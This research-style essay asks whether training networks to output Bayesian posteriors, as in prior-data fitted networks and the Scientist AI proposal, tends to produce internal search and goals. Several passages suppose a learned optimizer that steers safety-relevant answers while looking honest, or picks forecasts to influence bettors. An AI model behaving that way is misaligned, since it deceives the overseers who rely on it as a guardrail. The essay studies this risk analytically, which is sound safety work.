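# Does training a network to infer posteriors favor learned search? The compression and task-diversity arguments

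## Training a network to map datasets to posteriors

Bayesian inference revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses using data. Exact inference requires a calculation over every hypothesis, which is infeasible for most interesting collections of hypotheses. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the result. Such a network takes a whole dataset as input and returns probabilities, often in under a second.

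Training scores only the network's answers, not how it computes them. According to one argument in AI safety, if there are enough hypotheses and the datasets are varied enough, the most compact way to answer well is a general inference procedure, and this procedure will be an internal search, perhaps with goals of its own. Whether that conclusion follows depends first on what the training requires of the network.

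### Bayes' rule with two coins

A hypothesis here is a procedure for generating data. Suppose four in five coins in a bag are fair, and the rest are bent and land heads three times in four. Someone draws a coin, flips it three times and gets three heads.

The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any flip: 0.8 for a fair coin, 0.2 for a bent one. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data that actually came up. For the fair coin that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and for the bent coin 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.422. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

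$$p(h \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(D \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *D* is the dataset, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses. The two products are 0.100 and 0.084, which add up to 0.184. Dividing each product by this sum gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data, which is 0.54 for fair and 0.46 for bent. Three heads in a row have more than doubled the probability of a bent coin, but a fair coin is still more likely.

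Often the thing wanted is a forecast of the next observation, and for this one need not decide which coin it is. The posterior predictive distribution averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, with their posterior probabilities as weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{h} p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid D)$$

Here *y* is the unknown value and *x* is whatever is given about the new case (for a coin flip, nothing). For a continuum of hypotheses, an integral replaces the sum. For the fourth flip, the formula gives 0.54 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.75, or about 0.61 for heads. Neither coin has that chance of heads, because the figure combines the randomness of the flip with uncertainty about which coin it is. A forecaster who chose only the likelier hypothesis would answer 0.5 and ignore the uncertainty about the coin.

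### When there are too many hypotheses to add up

The sums become hard to compute when there are many hypotheses. With two coins they have two terms, but they have far more when the hypotheses are causal graphs, which are diagrams without loops whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about four billion billion. Splitting the task into pieces doesn't remove the difficulty. One routine piece is adding up scores over all the possible sets of direct causes of a single variable, and *How to Marginalize in Causal Structure Learning?* (2025) explains that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of candidate causes. Practical methods shortlist a few likely causes and ignore the rest.

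Computing the posterior is even harder when the hypotheses are programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, finding out what data a program predicts requires running it, and no general method can determine in advance which programs will stop.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a question about rain and wet grass can require such a sum. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over every other way the grass could have become wet, including snow, sleet and an unmentioned sprinkler. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unstated variables.

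Statisticians have long had ways around this. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeatedly proposes a move to another hypothesis, scores it against the data and the prior, and accepts or rejects it, so that it visits each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts one member until it is close to the posterior. MCMC in particular is literally a search through hypotheses, designed by people. Both methods normally start from scratch with each new dataset.

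### Training on simulated datasets

Amortized inference moves computation to an earlier stage. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but it is done once, and repeated use of the network makes up for it, as *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) explains. The term comes from accounting, and researchers use it loosely. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) sets out a stricter sense, in which the trained network must approximate the target distribution for any dataset of the relevant kind without further training or another approximation algorithm. This excludes a network that learns only the likelihood and then relies on MCMC.

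Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, gave the method the form that matters most here, the prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Its training loop is short:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that hypothesis.
3. Hide one value in the dataset.
4. Feed the rest to the network, which outputs a probability for each possible hidden value. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one (the "log loss").
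5. Adjust the network slightly to lower the loss, and start again with a new hypothesis.

In practice, each step uses many datasets and hides several values at once, but the method is essentially the same. It only requires drawing samples from the prior, whereas MCMC needs a formula for the prior times the likelihood, which is unknown for many simulators.

In the coin example, a trainer would draw a coin from the bag, flip it four times, show the network the first three results and have it predict the fourth. Out of a million such rounds, about 184,000 begin with three heads, and about 113,000 of those have a fourth. The ratio is 0.61, which is the posterior predictive probability that Bayes' rule gave above. The network only has to match this frequency in the simulated data, so the trainer never needs to apply Bayes' rule or tell the network which coin was drawn.

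The trainer can also hide the hypothesis. If the network has to predict which coin produced the flips instead of what comes next, the same loop trains it toward the posterior, 0.54 and 0.46. Parnell, Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second*, did this for a standard problem in ecology, working out an animal's diet from the chemistry of its tissues. They simulated millions of datasets with known diets and trained each network for about two days on two graphics processors. A trained network can then fit a new dataset in under a second, while MCMC takes minutes to hours, but average accuracy is 3 to 4% lower in the usual cases. One analysis of 3,600 fits took an hour and would have taken about half a year with MCMC.

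For causal graphs, *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes the idea as approximating the posterior directly instead of searching the enormous space of graphs. This is true of the code people write, but the trained network that replaces the programmed search may itself carry out something like a search.

### Why log loss leads to the posterior

The coin example generalizes, and the proof that Müller and colleagues give is only a few lines long. Sort all the simulated cases into groups, so that within a group the network receives exactly the same input, the same *x* and the same *D*. Within each group the hidden values are distributed according to *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*), which is just what the posterior predictive distribution means. Write *p* for that distribution and *q* for the network's answer. The average log loss in the group splits into two parts:

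$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of *p*, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect forecaster. It does not depend on the network. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from *p* to *q*, the extra loss from forecasting with *q* when the data follow *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution for every dataset.

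After three heads, a network that gives the Bayesian answer, 0.61, has an average loss of 0.96 bits. The loss is 1.00 bits if it answers 0.5, as if the coin were certainly fair, and 1.03 bits if it answers 0.75, as if the coin were certainly bent. The KL divergences are the differences, about 0.04 and 0.06 bits. On this input, only these small differences push the network from a crude answer toward the Bayesian one.

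Averaging the divergence over all the datasets that the prior generates gives the amortization error:

$$\mathcal{A}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x,D)\big)\right]$$

This definition comes from *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026), which traces the error to three causes. The network may be too small to represent the exact function, the number of simulated datasets is finite, and the training algorithm may fail to find the network's best weights. Simulating more datasets reduces the error from the second cause but does not by itself fix the other two. Hülskamp and colleagues found that networks that track the posterior predictive distribution very well still err on inputs that are rare under the prior.

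That pattern is expected because the loss is an average over simulated datasets. A dataset that appears once in a billion simulations contributes almost nothing to the loss, so a network can have a tiny amortization error and still be badly wrong on that dataset. The amortization error also doesn't include the harm from a poorly chosen prior. If real data come from a process that the simulator never produces, even a perfect PFN computes the correct posterior for the wrong prior.

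The proof shows which function from inputs to outputs has the lowest loss, but not the steps by which a network might compute it. It does not even require the network to represent the hypotheses. Müller and colleagues stress that their networks approximate the predictive distribution directly, without constructing the posterior from which the textbook formula derives it.

### Inside a forward pass

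Most PFNs are transformers, the type of neural network used in large language models. A transformer for tables first turns each row of the dataset into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every row's vector with a mixture of information from other rows, in proportions that depend on the vectors. A second operation transforms each vector separately. The row with the hidden value goes through the same layers, where attention adds information from the other rows to its vector. The last step turns this vector into probabilities for the hidden value, for instance the bars of a histogram.

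The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what each of these operations does. The diet networks of Parnell and colleagues have 17.4 million weights in eight layers. A forward pass is one run from input to output. The weights stay fixed during the pass, so the dataset affects only the intermediate vectors, which are discarded afterward.

This makes the common name for the process, in-context learning, slightly misleading. The network adapts its predictions to the rows it receives without changing any weights. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the switch as replacing parameter fitting with conditioning. Language models do something similar when they continue the pattern of a few worked examples in a prompt. Every prediction still requires a pass over the entire dataset, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026)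 notes that the computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. More rows increase the computation within each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

A PFN maps a dataset to a posterior using a fixed stack of layers, and no programmer specified what those layers compute. The network might compare the new dataset with patterns from its training data, apply a patchwork of rules, or carry out something that resembles MCMC. The training loss is the same in all these cases if the outputs agree.

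### The Scientist AI proposal

This hardly matters to ecologists as long as the estimates are good, but it matters a great deal for a proposal that would rely on such a network for safety. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that the gravest risks of advanced AI come from agents, which are systems that act in the world to bring about outcomes they prefer. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without preferring anything.

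In this design, a world model generates causal theories and weights them by posterior probability, under a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Since nobody can enumerate the theories, the inference machine is a neural network that amortizes the calculation, trained in part on data simulated from the world model. The network would need to be large even if the theories were short. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, which needs a large network to play well even though its rules fit on one page of code.

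The trained predictor takes a statement and returns a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, gives the example of a predictor that returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. One intended use is as a guardrail. The predictor would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI system causes harm, and software around it would block the action if that probability were too high.

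Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that such a system would have no goals. The training objective depends on a fixed body of data and never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. The system keeps no memory between queries, so a plan could not persist from one to the next. It can only output probabilities. The objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian answer, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

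The last of these reasons is a more general form of the proof from log loss, and it has the same gap. It describes the optimum, but an actual network stops short of that and contains whatever machinery training found on the way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the proposal, acknowledges this. It argues formally that training is unlikely to yield a dangerous predictor, but it also names a remaining concern, which is that the network's weights could contain an optimizer that nobody designed and that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that bear on safety. A low amortization error would not rule this out, because the error is averaged over the training datasets, and an optimizer that answers correctly on nearly all of them scores almost as well as an honest calculation.

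## Stored answers, heuristics, general inference and search

Several quite different computations could produce the same low amortization error, and a coin example shows how they differ. The coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is unknown, and the prior is uniform between 0 and 1. After 14 heads in 20 flips, the exact posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is 15/22, or about 0.682.

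### Five ways to forecast a coin

A network could store one forecast for each possible sequence of flips. For 20 flips, that table needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. The order of the flips carries no information about the bias, so a table indexed by the number of heads gives the same forecasts with 21 entries.

The network could instead rely on heuristics, which are rules that give good answers on a limited class of inputs and do not come from the posterior in general. One such rule is to report the share of heads so far, but never less than 0.05 or more than 0.95. After 14 heads in 20 flips, it gives 0.70. Averaged over all datasets of 20 flips, the rule scores only about 0.004 bits per forecast worse than the exact answer, so training on such datasets would do little to replace it. A real network might contain many such rules, each covering some of the inputs.

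A third possibility is a fixed formula. Write θ for the bias, *n* for the number of flips and *k* for the number of heads. Averaging over all biases gives

$$p(\text{heads} \mid k, n) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which holds for every *n*. The integrals run over every possible bias, but someone only has to solve them once. A network that applies the rule counts, adds and divides without evaluating any particular bias.

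*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives such exact formulas for two standard problems besides coin flips, linear regression and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Some families with discrete hypotheses have them too. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) considers two equally likely coins, one landing on side A with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2. If *s* is the number of A's minus the number of B's, the posterior probability of the first coin is 4ˢ/(1 + 4ˢ), whatever the length of the sequence.

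Hypothesis search instead generates candidate hypotheses, scores each by its fit to the data and the prior, and selects or weights them. The candidates might be the nine biases 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. With a flat prior, the score of a bias θ after 14 heads in 20 flips is θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶. Averaging the nine biases with these scores as weights gives 0.682, which agrees with Laplace's rule to three decimal places. A fine enough grid would agree this closely on any dataset. Laplace's rule and a search over such a grid are both general inference procedures, because each uses the same computation to produce the right forecast for every dataset in the family.

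Goal-directed search also generates and scores candidates, but its candidates are outputs or actions, scored by the value of their consequences. Suppose people bet on the coin after hearing the network's forecast, and a computation inside the network ranks outcomes by the size of the bets. It would predict the betting that would follow an announcement of 0.68 and one of 0.95, then output whichever forecast led to more. If accurate forecasts attracted the most money, the output would again be 0.682.

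### Telling the computations apart

Forecasts for 20 flips barely separate these possibilities. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the general problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A model that runs an internal optimization and a model made of heuristics can behave identically in training and then generalize in very different ways. Datasets of other lengths do separate the coin forecasters:

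| Computation | 14 heads in 20 | 3 heads in 3 | 680 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for 20 flips | 0.682 | no entry | no entry |
| Share of heads, kept between 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.680 |
| Laplace's rule (exact) | 0.682 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Search over nine biases | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.700 |

Goal-directed search has no row in the table because its forecasts depend on their consequences as well as on the flips. To detect it from behavior, a tester would have to hold the flips fixed and change the consequences of the forecast.

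*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) trained recurrent networks, which read one observation at a time and carry a memory state forward, on the task described here, 20 flips with a uniform prior, and on 13 others. After training, the networks' forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The networks also continued to track the exact answer on sequences of 30 steps, which a table built for 20 could not do.

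In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) got similar results with two-layer transformers. They trained one on coins with biases drawn from the uniform prior and another on coins whose bias was always 0.2 or 0.8. According to exact Bayesian calculation, knowing the narrower prior should reduce the loss on the second kind of coin by 2.290 bits over 256 forecasts. The transformers' losses differed by 2.293 bits, but Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

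Tests like these need a task with a known posterior and too many possible inputs to memorize. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) gives this as its reason for using artificial tasks. Nobody knows the exact posterior for natural language, so experiments on ordinary text cannot distinguish Bayesian computation from heuristics or memorized templates.

Recovering a posterior from a network does not show how the network works. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers one from a transformer trained only to predict the next coin flip, by having it generate 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. The method would work just as well on a program that applied Laplace's rule. The share of heads in each long continuation would be close to a random draw from the posterior over the coin's bias, even though the program never represents that bias.

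The remaining option is to examine the networks' internal states. Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks' memory states with those of an ideal predictor, which for coins keeps only the counts of heads and tails. They found that the ideal predictor could simulate the networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the ideal predictor accurately. They attribute this to the networks retaining more information than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal predictor in the same state but may leave a network in two different states, which the training loss does not penalize.

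Such comparisons can mislead because the counts can be present in a network that doesn't use them. In the tasks where the network had to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, even untrained networks had states that matched the ideal ones fairly well, probably because a random network gives almost every history its own state.

Interventions give stronger evidence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the forecasts changed. In networks that generalized to new chains, the important connections formed a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what came next, which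 is close to applying a fixed formula to counts.

In networks that failed on new chains, the circuit condensed the sequence into a representation of which training chain it came from, then used this to retrieve the chain's stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call this memorization, but such a network responds correctly even to new sequences if they come from a chain it has stored. It stores a list of hypotheses in its weights and infers at run time which one applies, so it falls somewhere between stored answers and hypothesis search.

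### Optimizers defined by what happens inside

The worry about learned search comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar things for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition does not depend on how the system behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched possible designs for one that would hold water.

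Laplace's rule resembles the bottle cap in this respect. Its forecasts minimize the expected loss, and people used mathematics to find it, but applying the rule involves no search. A table is not an optimizer either, even if a search produced every entry.

Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that trains a neural network the base optimizer. If the trained network itself runs a search guided by an internal objective, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the internal objective its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. Programmers choose the loss but not the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good scores in training and may not produce them afterward.

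The words "or similar" leave some doubt about whether hypotheses count as elements of the search space. If they do, a network that scores nine biases and picks the best is a mesa-optimizer whose objective is fit to the data. Such a network seems harmless and is very different from one that picks forecasts to influence gamblers. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with coherent but unsafe objectives. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

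Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the definition also omits control, in which a system acts along a single path and corrects itself as it goes. The definition covers selection, in which a process tries out options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Controllers range from simple ones like thermostats to very complicated ones like plants. A guided missile may even model its target's movements and still steer by formula. Something could therefore push hard toward an outcome without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense, so ruling out internal search would not rule out every kind of goal pursuit.

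Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a related line according to when the work happens. A direct optimizer tackles each new problem from scratch, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves for the current position. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems a function that maps a problem straight to a solution. In symbols, with *L*(*a*, *D*) for the loss of answer *a* on problem *D*, the two solve

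$$a^*(D) = \arg\min_a L(a, D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w^* = \arg\min_w \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(f_w(D), D)\big]$$

The left-hand minimization is repeated for every *D*. The right-hand one is done once, to train the network for amortized inference, where *w* is the network's weights and *f*(*D*) is its output. Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to fail differently. With more computing power, a direct optimizer's behavior can move arbitrarily far from what it was before, whereas an amortized optimizer can only generalize from its training data.

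A PFN is amortized by construction. In Millidge's terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether amortized training tends to create a direct optimizer inside the learned function. It could do so because, for some problems, the best way to get the right answer is to solve the case at hand. Millidge is unsure, but thinks a powerful direct optimizer would be hard to build in a forward pass of fixed length, without loops or branching. "Amortized" and "direct" describe how a system came to give its answers, so a network can be amortized when seen from outside and still contain a direct optimizer.

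### Gradient steps, sampling and message passing

These definitions are clear for bottle caps and chess programs. The computations that might plausibly occur inside a PFN are harder to classify.

Gradient steps can find the most probable bias of a coin after 14 heads in 20 flips. The estimate starts at 0.5 and repeatedly moves by 0.01 times the slope of the log posterior. It goes to 0.66, 0.696 and then 0.700, where it stays. Each intermediate value is a candidate bias, and the slope measures how its fit would change if it moved. This is a limited form of hypothesis search because it considers only one candidate at a time.

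Writers on learned search disagree about whether cases like this count as search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* reserves the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates before returning the best, and treats it as a matter of degree. In the comments, its author says that five gradient steps over a billion parameters would not be very search-like, since most of the work would be in supplying the starting point and the error signal. John Wentworth, who has argued that training favors search, uses the word for any method that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a good solution. The author objects that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving linear equations that never considers alternative answers. The objection matters for PFNs because gradient steps and elimination give the same answer to a linear regression. Calling both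 of them search would make "general inference is search" true almost by definition, and so not very informative about what the network does.

MCMC is a clearer case of hypothesis search. A sampler whose current candidate bias is 0.5 might propose moving to 0.7. The data make 0.7 about 5.2 times as probable, so the sampler always accepts that move. It accepts the reverse move about 19% of the time, so it keeps returning to the less probable candidate. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition awkwardly, because the sampler has explicit candidates and an explicit score but isn't designed to find the highest-scoring candidate. The score also doesn't depend on what anyone will do with the forecast.

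Belief propagation computes the probability of each variable in a network of linked variables by passing messages between neighbors. In a row of 20 coins where each coin's result influences the next, there are 2²⁰ joint outcomes, but the algorithm needs only 19 messages in each direction, each consisting of two numbers, to find every coin's exact probability. Because no message describes a complete outcome, the algorithm never proposes or scores a candidate. IEEE's *Belief propagation* explains that a single forward and backward pass is exact when the links form a tree. When the links contain loops, the algorithm repeats its rounds of messages and often settles on a good approximation, but this is not guaranteed.

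So a huge hypothesis space does not by itself make search necessary if it has structure that a formula or a few messages can exploit. But the boundary between inference and search is not sharp here either. *Message-Passing Algorithms for Optimization and Inference* (Yedidia, 2011) surveys a family of algorithms that can do both tasks. Messages that use sums average over all configurations, and replacing the sums with minimization finds the single best configuration, both without listing the candidates.

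Trained networks may be messier than any of these textbook algorithms. *clarifying mesa optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of deliberate search but does no search in that second. The post also points out that attention could technically count as search because it scans many inputs and reweights them, which would make every transformer a mesa-optimizer.

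A usable test has to be stricter than that. Hypothesis search requires internal states that stand for distinct candidate hypotheses, a score for each that depends on the data, and an output that depends on the scores. An experimenter who found the nine biases inside a network and raised the score for a bias of 0.3 should see the forecast fall toward 0.3. For goal-directed search, the candidates would be outputs, and the experimenter would change the network's internal estimate of what each would lead to.

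### Six premises

The argument that training for posteriors produces search, and perhaps goals, builds mainly on two suggestions by Hubinger and colleagues, that search is a compressed form of a complex policy and that diverse environments favor it. Applied to a network that maps datasets to posteriors, it needs six premises:

1. The shortest program that maps every dataset in a rich family to its posterior is a general inference procedure.
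2. Diverse training tasks push a network toward such a procedure, because stored answers and heuristics cover too few of the datasets.
3. Large networks still favor short maps, although they have room for long ones.
4. A network of fixed depth can run the procedure in one forward pass.
5. When the hypotheses form a combinatorial space, as causal graphs and programs do, the procedure is a search through them.
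6. Learned search brings goals, so that the network comes to choose its outputs for what they would bring about.

In the coin example, a network can forecast well without general inference or search. Laplace's rule is far shorter than a table of a million entries and covers every number of flips, and two layers are enough to match its forecasts closely. Nobody has found a comparably simple formula for causal graphs or programs, so the argument for learned search is based on those cases instead.

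The conclusion about goals depends on all six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. If a premise fails, goals might still arise some other way, and what the network learns would depend on which premise failed. If training does not push large networks toward short maps, they could learn a mass of heuristics even where a neat general procedure exists. If only the step to goals fails, the network searches for the best explanation of the data.

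## How short a program can map any dataset to its posterior

According to premise 1, the shortest program that maps every dataset in a rich family to its posterior is a general inference procedure. Two mathematical bounds settle part of this claim by determining, up to a constant, how long such a program must be, whatever method it uses.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. It is a property of the function, the pairing of inputs with outputs, rather than of any particular program. The table of 1,048,576 coin forecasts takes up millions of bits, but the function it computes has very low complexity because one line of code that counts heads and applies Laplace's rule gives the same answers.

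*K* depends somewhat on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of the interpreter. That length doesn't depend on the function, but it can be thousands of bits. There is also no general method for computing *K*. Writing a program that computes the function shows that *K* is at most that program's length, but it is usually impossible to prove that no shorter program would work.

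### Enumerate, weight and normalize

Suppose the hypotheses form a finite or infinite list, and a computer can calculate the prior and the likelihood. A generic program can then find the posterior for any dataset by going down the list and applying Bayes' rule, keeping a running total of prior times likelihood.

If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the program needs a rule for when to stop. The prior probabilities add up to one, so the program can always calculate how much prior probability remains. The likelihood of discrete data never exceeds one, so the remaining hypotheses can add at most that amount to the sum of prior times likelihood. The program stops once that amount is negligible compared with the running sum, and a stricter threshold can make the error as small as desired.

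Only the prior and the likelihood change from one problem to another, which gives the upper bound:

$$K(\text{posterior map}) \le K(\text{prior, likelihood}) + c$$

The constant *c* is the length of the generic loop, a few lines in most languages. The same loop works for coins and causal graphs, and for programs if the prior covers only those with a limited running time. A prior over all programs breaks the assumption, because the loop could run forever on one that never stops.

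Continuous hypotheses can also rule out a short program that maps any dataset to its posterior. *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) shows that a computer can sometimes sample two quantities together even though no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

The bound does not account for running time. The loop for causal graphs on ten variables is as short as the loop for two coins, but it has vastly more hypotheses to go through.

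### Recovering the prior from the predictions

The converse bound comes from using the map over and over. Suppose a program returns the posterior predictive distribution for any dataset. To find the probability of a whole sequence, start with an empty dataset and get the probability of the first observation. Then add that observation to the dataset, get the probability of the second, and so on. The product is the probability of the sequence:

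$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias θ, Laplace's rule gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Averaging θ²(1 − θ) over all biases gives the same number. This average over hypotheses is the marginal probability of the sequence.

The multiplication loop is short, so the marginal distribution can be at most a constant longer than the predictive map. The reverse also holds, because dividing the probability of a longer sequence by that of a shorter one gives back the prediction. Therefore

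$$\big|K(\text{predictive map}) - K(\text{marginal distribution})\big| \le c'$$

The map cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the data it has to predict. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 kinds of coin, with biases drawn at random from 2²⁰ evenly spaced values. Specifying the set of biases takes about 11,500 bits, and for almost every such set, a program that forecasts correctly on all datasets must be about that long. A rich family therefore has a short map only if the family has a short description.

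In principle, a program for the marginal distribution could be much shorter than one for the prior and likelihood together, since hypotheses may differ in ways that never affect the data. *Computable de Finetti measures* (Freer and Roy, 2009) rules this out when the order of the observations carries no information, by showing that the marginal distribution and the prior over data-generating distributions are each computable from the other. A program that predicts such data well therefore contains the prior implicitly.

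These bounds support the part of premise 1 about generality. If the family is infinite, no table can hold all the answers, so every correct program has to calculate them. If it is finite but large, the generic loop is shorter than a table once the table takes more bits than the prior, the likelihood and the constant combined. But these bounds on length don't determine the algorithm, since programs close to the minimum length may work in entirely different ways.

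### Hidden parities

A parity puzzle shows how different they can be. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the positions in a 20-bit string. Each example is a random string, labeled 1 if it has an odd number of ones at the secret positions and 0 otherwise. The prior is uniform over the 2²⁰ possible subsets, and the task is to predict the label of a new string.

In a three-bit version, suppose that 110 and 011 both have the label 1. Adding the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 101, and adding their labels the same way gives 0, so the label of 101 must be 0. Two secrets fit the data: position 2 alone, or positions 1 and 3. Both give 101 the label 0, but they give 100 different labels, so the correct forecast for 100 is one half.

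Gaussian elimination makes this systematic. It treats each example as a linear equation and adds equations together to remove unknowns. If the new string is a sum of earlier strings, its label is the sum of their labels, and otherwise the forecast is exactly one half. This is the exact posterior predictive distribution, and the procedure never proposes a secret. In Python, with each string written as a number:

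```python
def f(D,x):
 B=[]
 for a,b in D+[(x,0)]:
  v=2*a+b
  for u in B:v=min(v,v^u)
  B+=[v]
 return v if v<2 else.5
```

For 30 examples, the inner line runs 465 times. More generally, solving *m* equations in *d* unknowns takes on the order of *md*² steps. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), drawing a random solution then takes only about *d*² more. Every secret that fits the data is equally probable, so this procedure samples exactly from the posterior without search.

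Now suppose that each label is wrong with probability 0.1. Elimination breaks down because errors accumulate when it adds equations. The sum of two labels is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of ten is wrong 45% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin flip. The obvious short program instead scores all 1,048,576 secrets. Each disagreement between a secret and a label divides that secret's posterior probability by nine:

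```python
def f(D,x):
 n=d=0
 for s in range(2**20):
  w=9**-sum((s&a).bit_count()%2!=b for a,b in D)
  n+=w*((s&x).bit_count()%2);d+=w
 return n/d
```

This is hypothesis search in the strict sense. The program returns the probability that the new string's true label is 1. With 100 examples, the true secret disagrees with about 10 labels and a typical wrong one with about 50, so the data usually leave little doubt about which secret is correct. Finding that secret takes most of the computation.

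The elimination program has about 110 characters and the search program about 140. Without the noise, the search program would shrink to about 125, so for noise-free labels elimination is both faster and slightly shorter. The difference of some 15 characters, or 120 bits, is small enough that another programming language could reverse it, so we can't choose between the two by length alone.

Whether noise makes search unavoidable is an open question. For 100 examples, the program above needs about 105 million comparisons to score every secret. A fast Walsh–Hadamard transform still scores every secret, but it needs only about 21 million additions because it shares work between similar secrets.

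The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm avoids listing them. It finds pairs of examples that agree on a block of positions and adds them so that the block cancels, then repeats this until few positions remain. According to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024), its running time for *n* bits is 2 to the power *O*(*n*/log *n*), only slightly better than exponential. It needs about as many examples as steps, far more than a typical dataset holds. A later variant needs only slightly more than *n* examples but takes longer, and researchers often assume that neither algorithm can be improved much.

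That was still the working assumption in 2026. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a hardness result on the premise that no polynomial-time method recovers the secret. Shiu's *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (2026) notes that the problem amounts to decoding a random linear code, and that the best conventional attacks take exponential time at the sizes cryptographers care about.

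Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables, takes exponential time. The paper's algorithm also counts the solutions. It doesn't immediately speed up noisy parity, because the straightforward translation to 3-SAT turns *n* secret bits into about *n*² variables.

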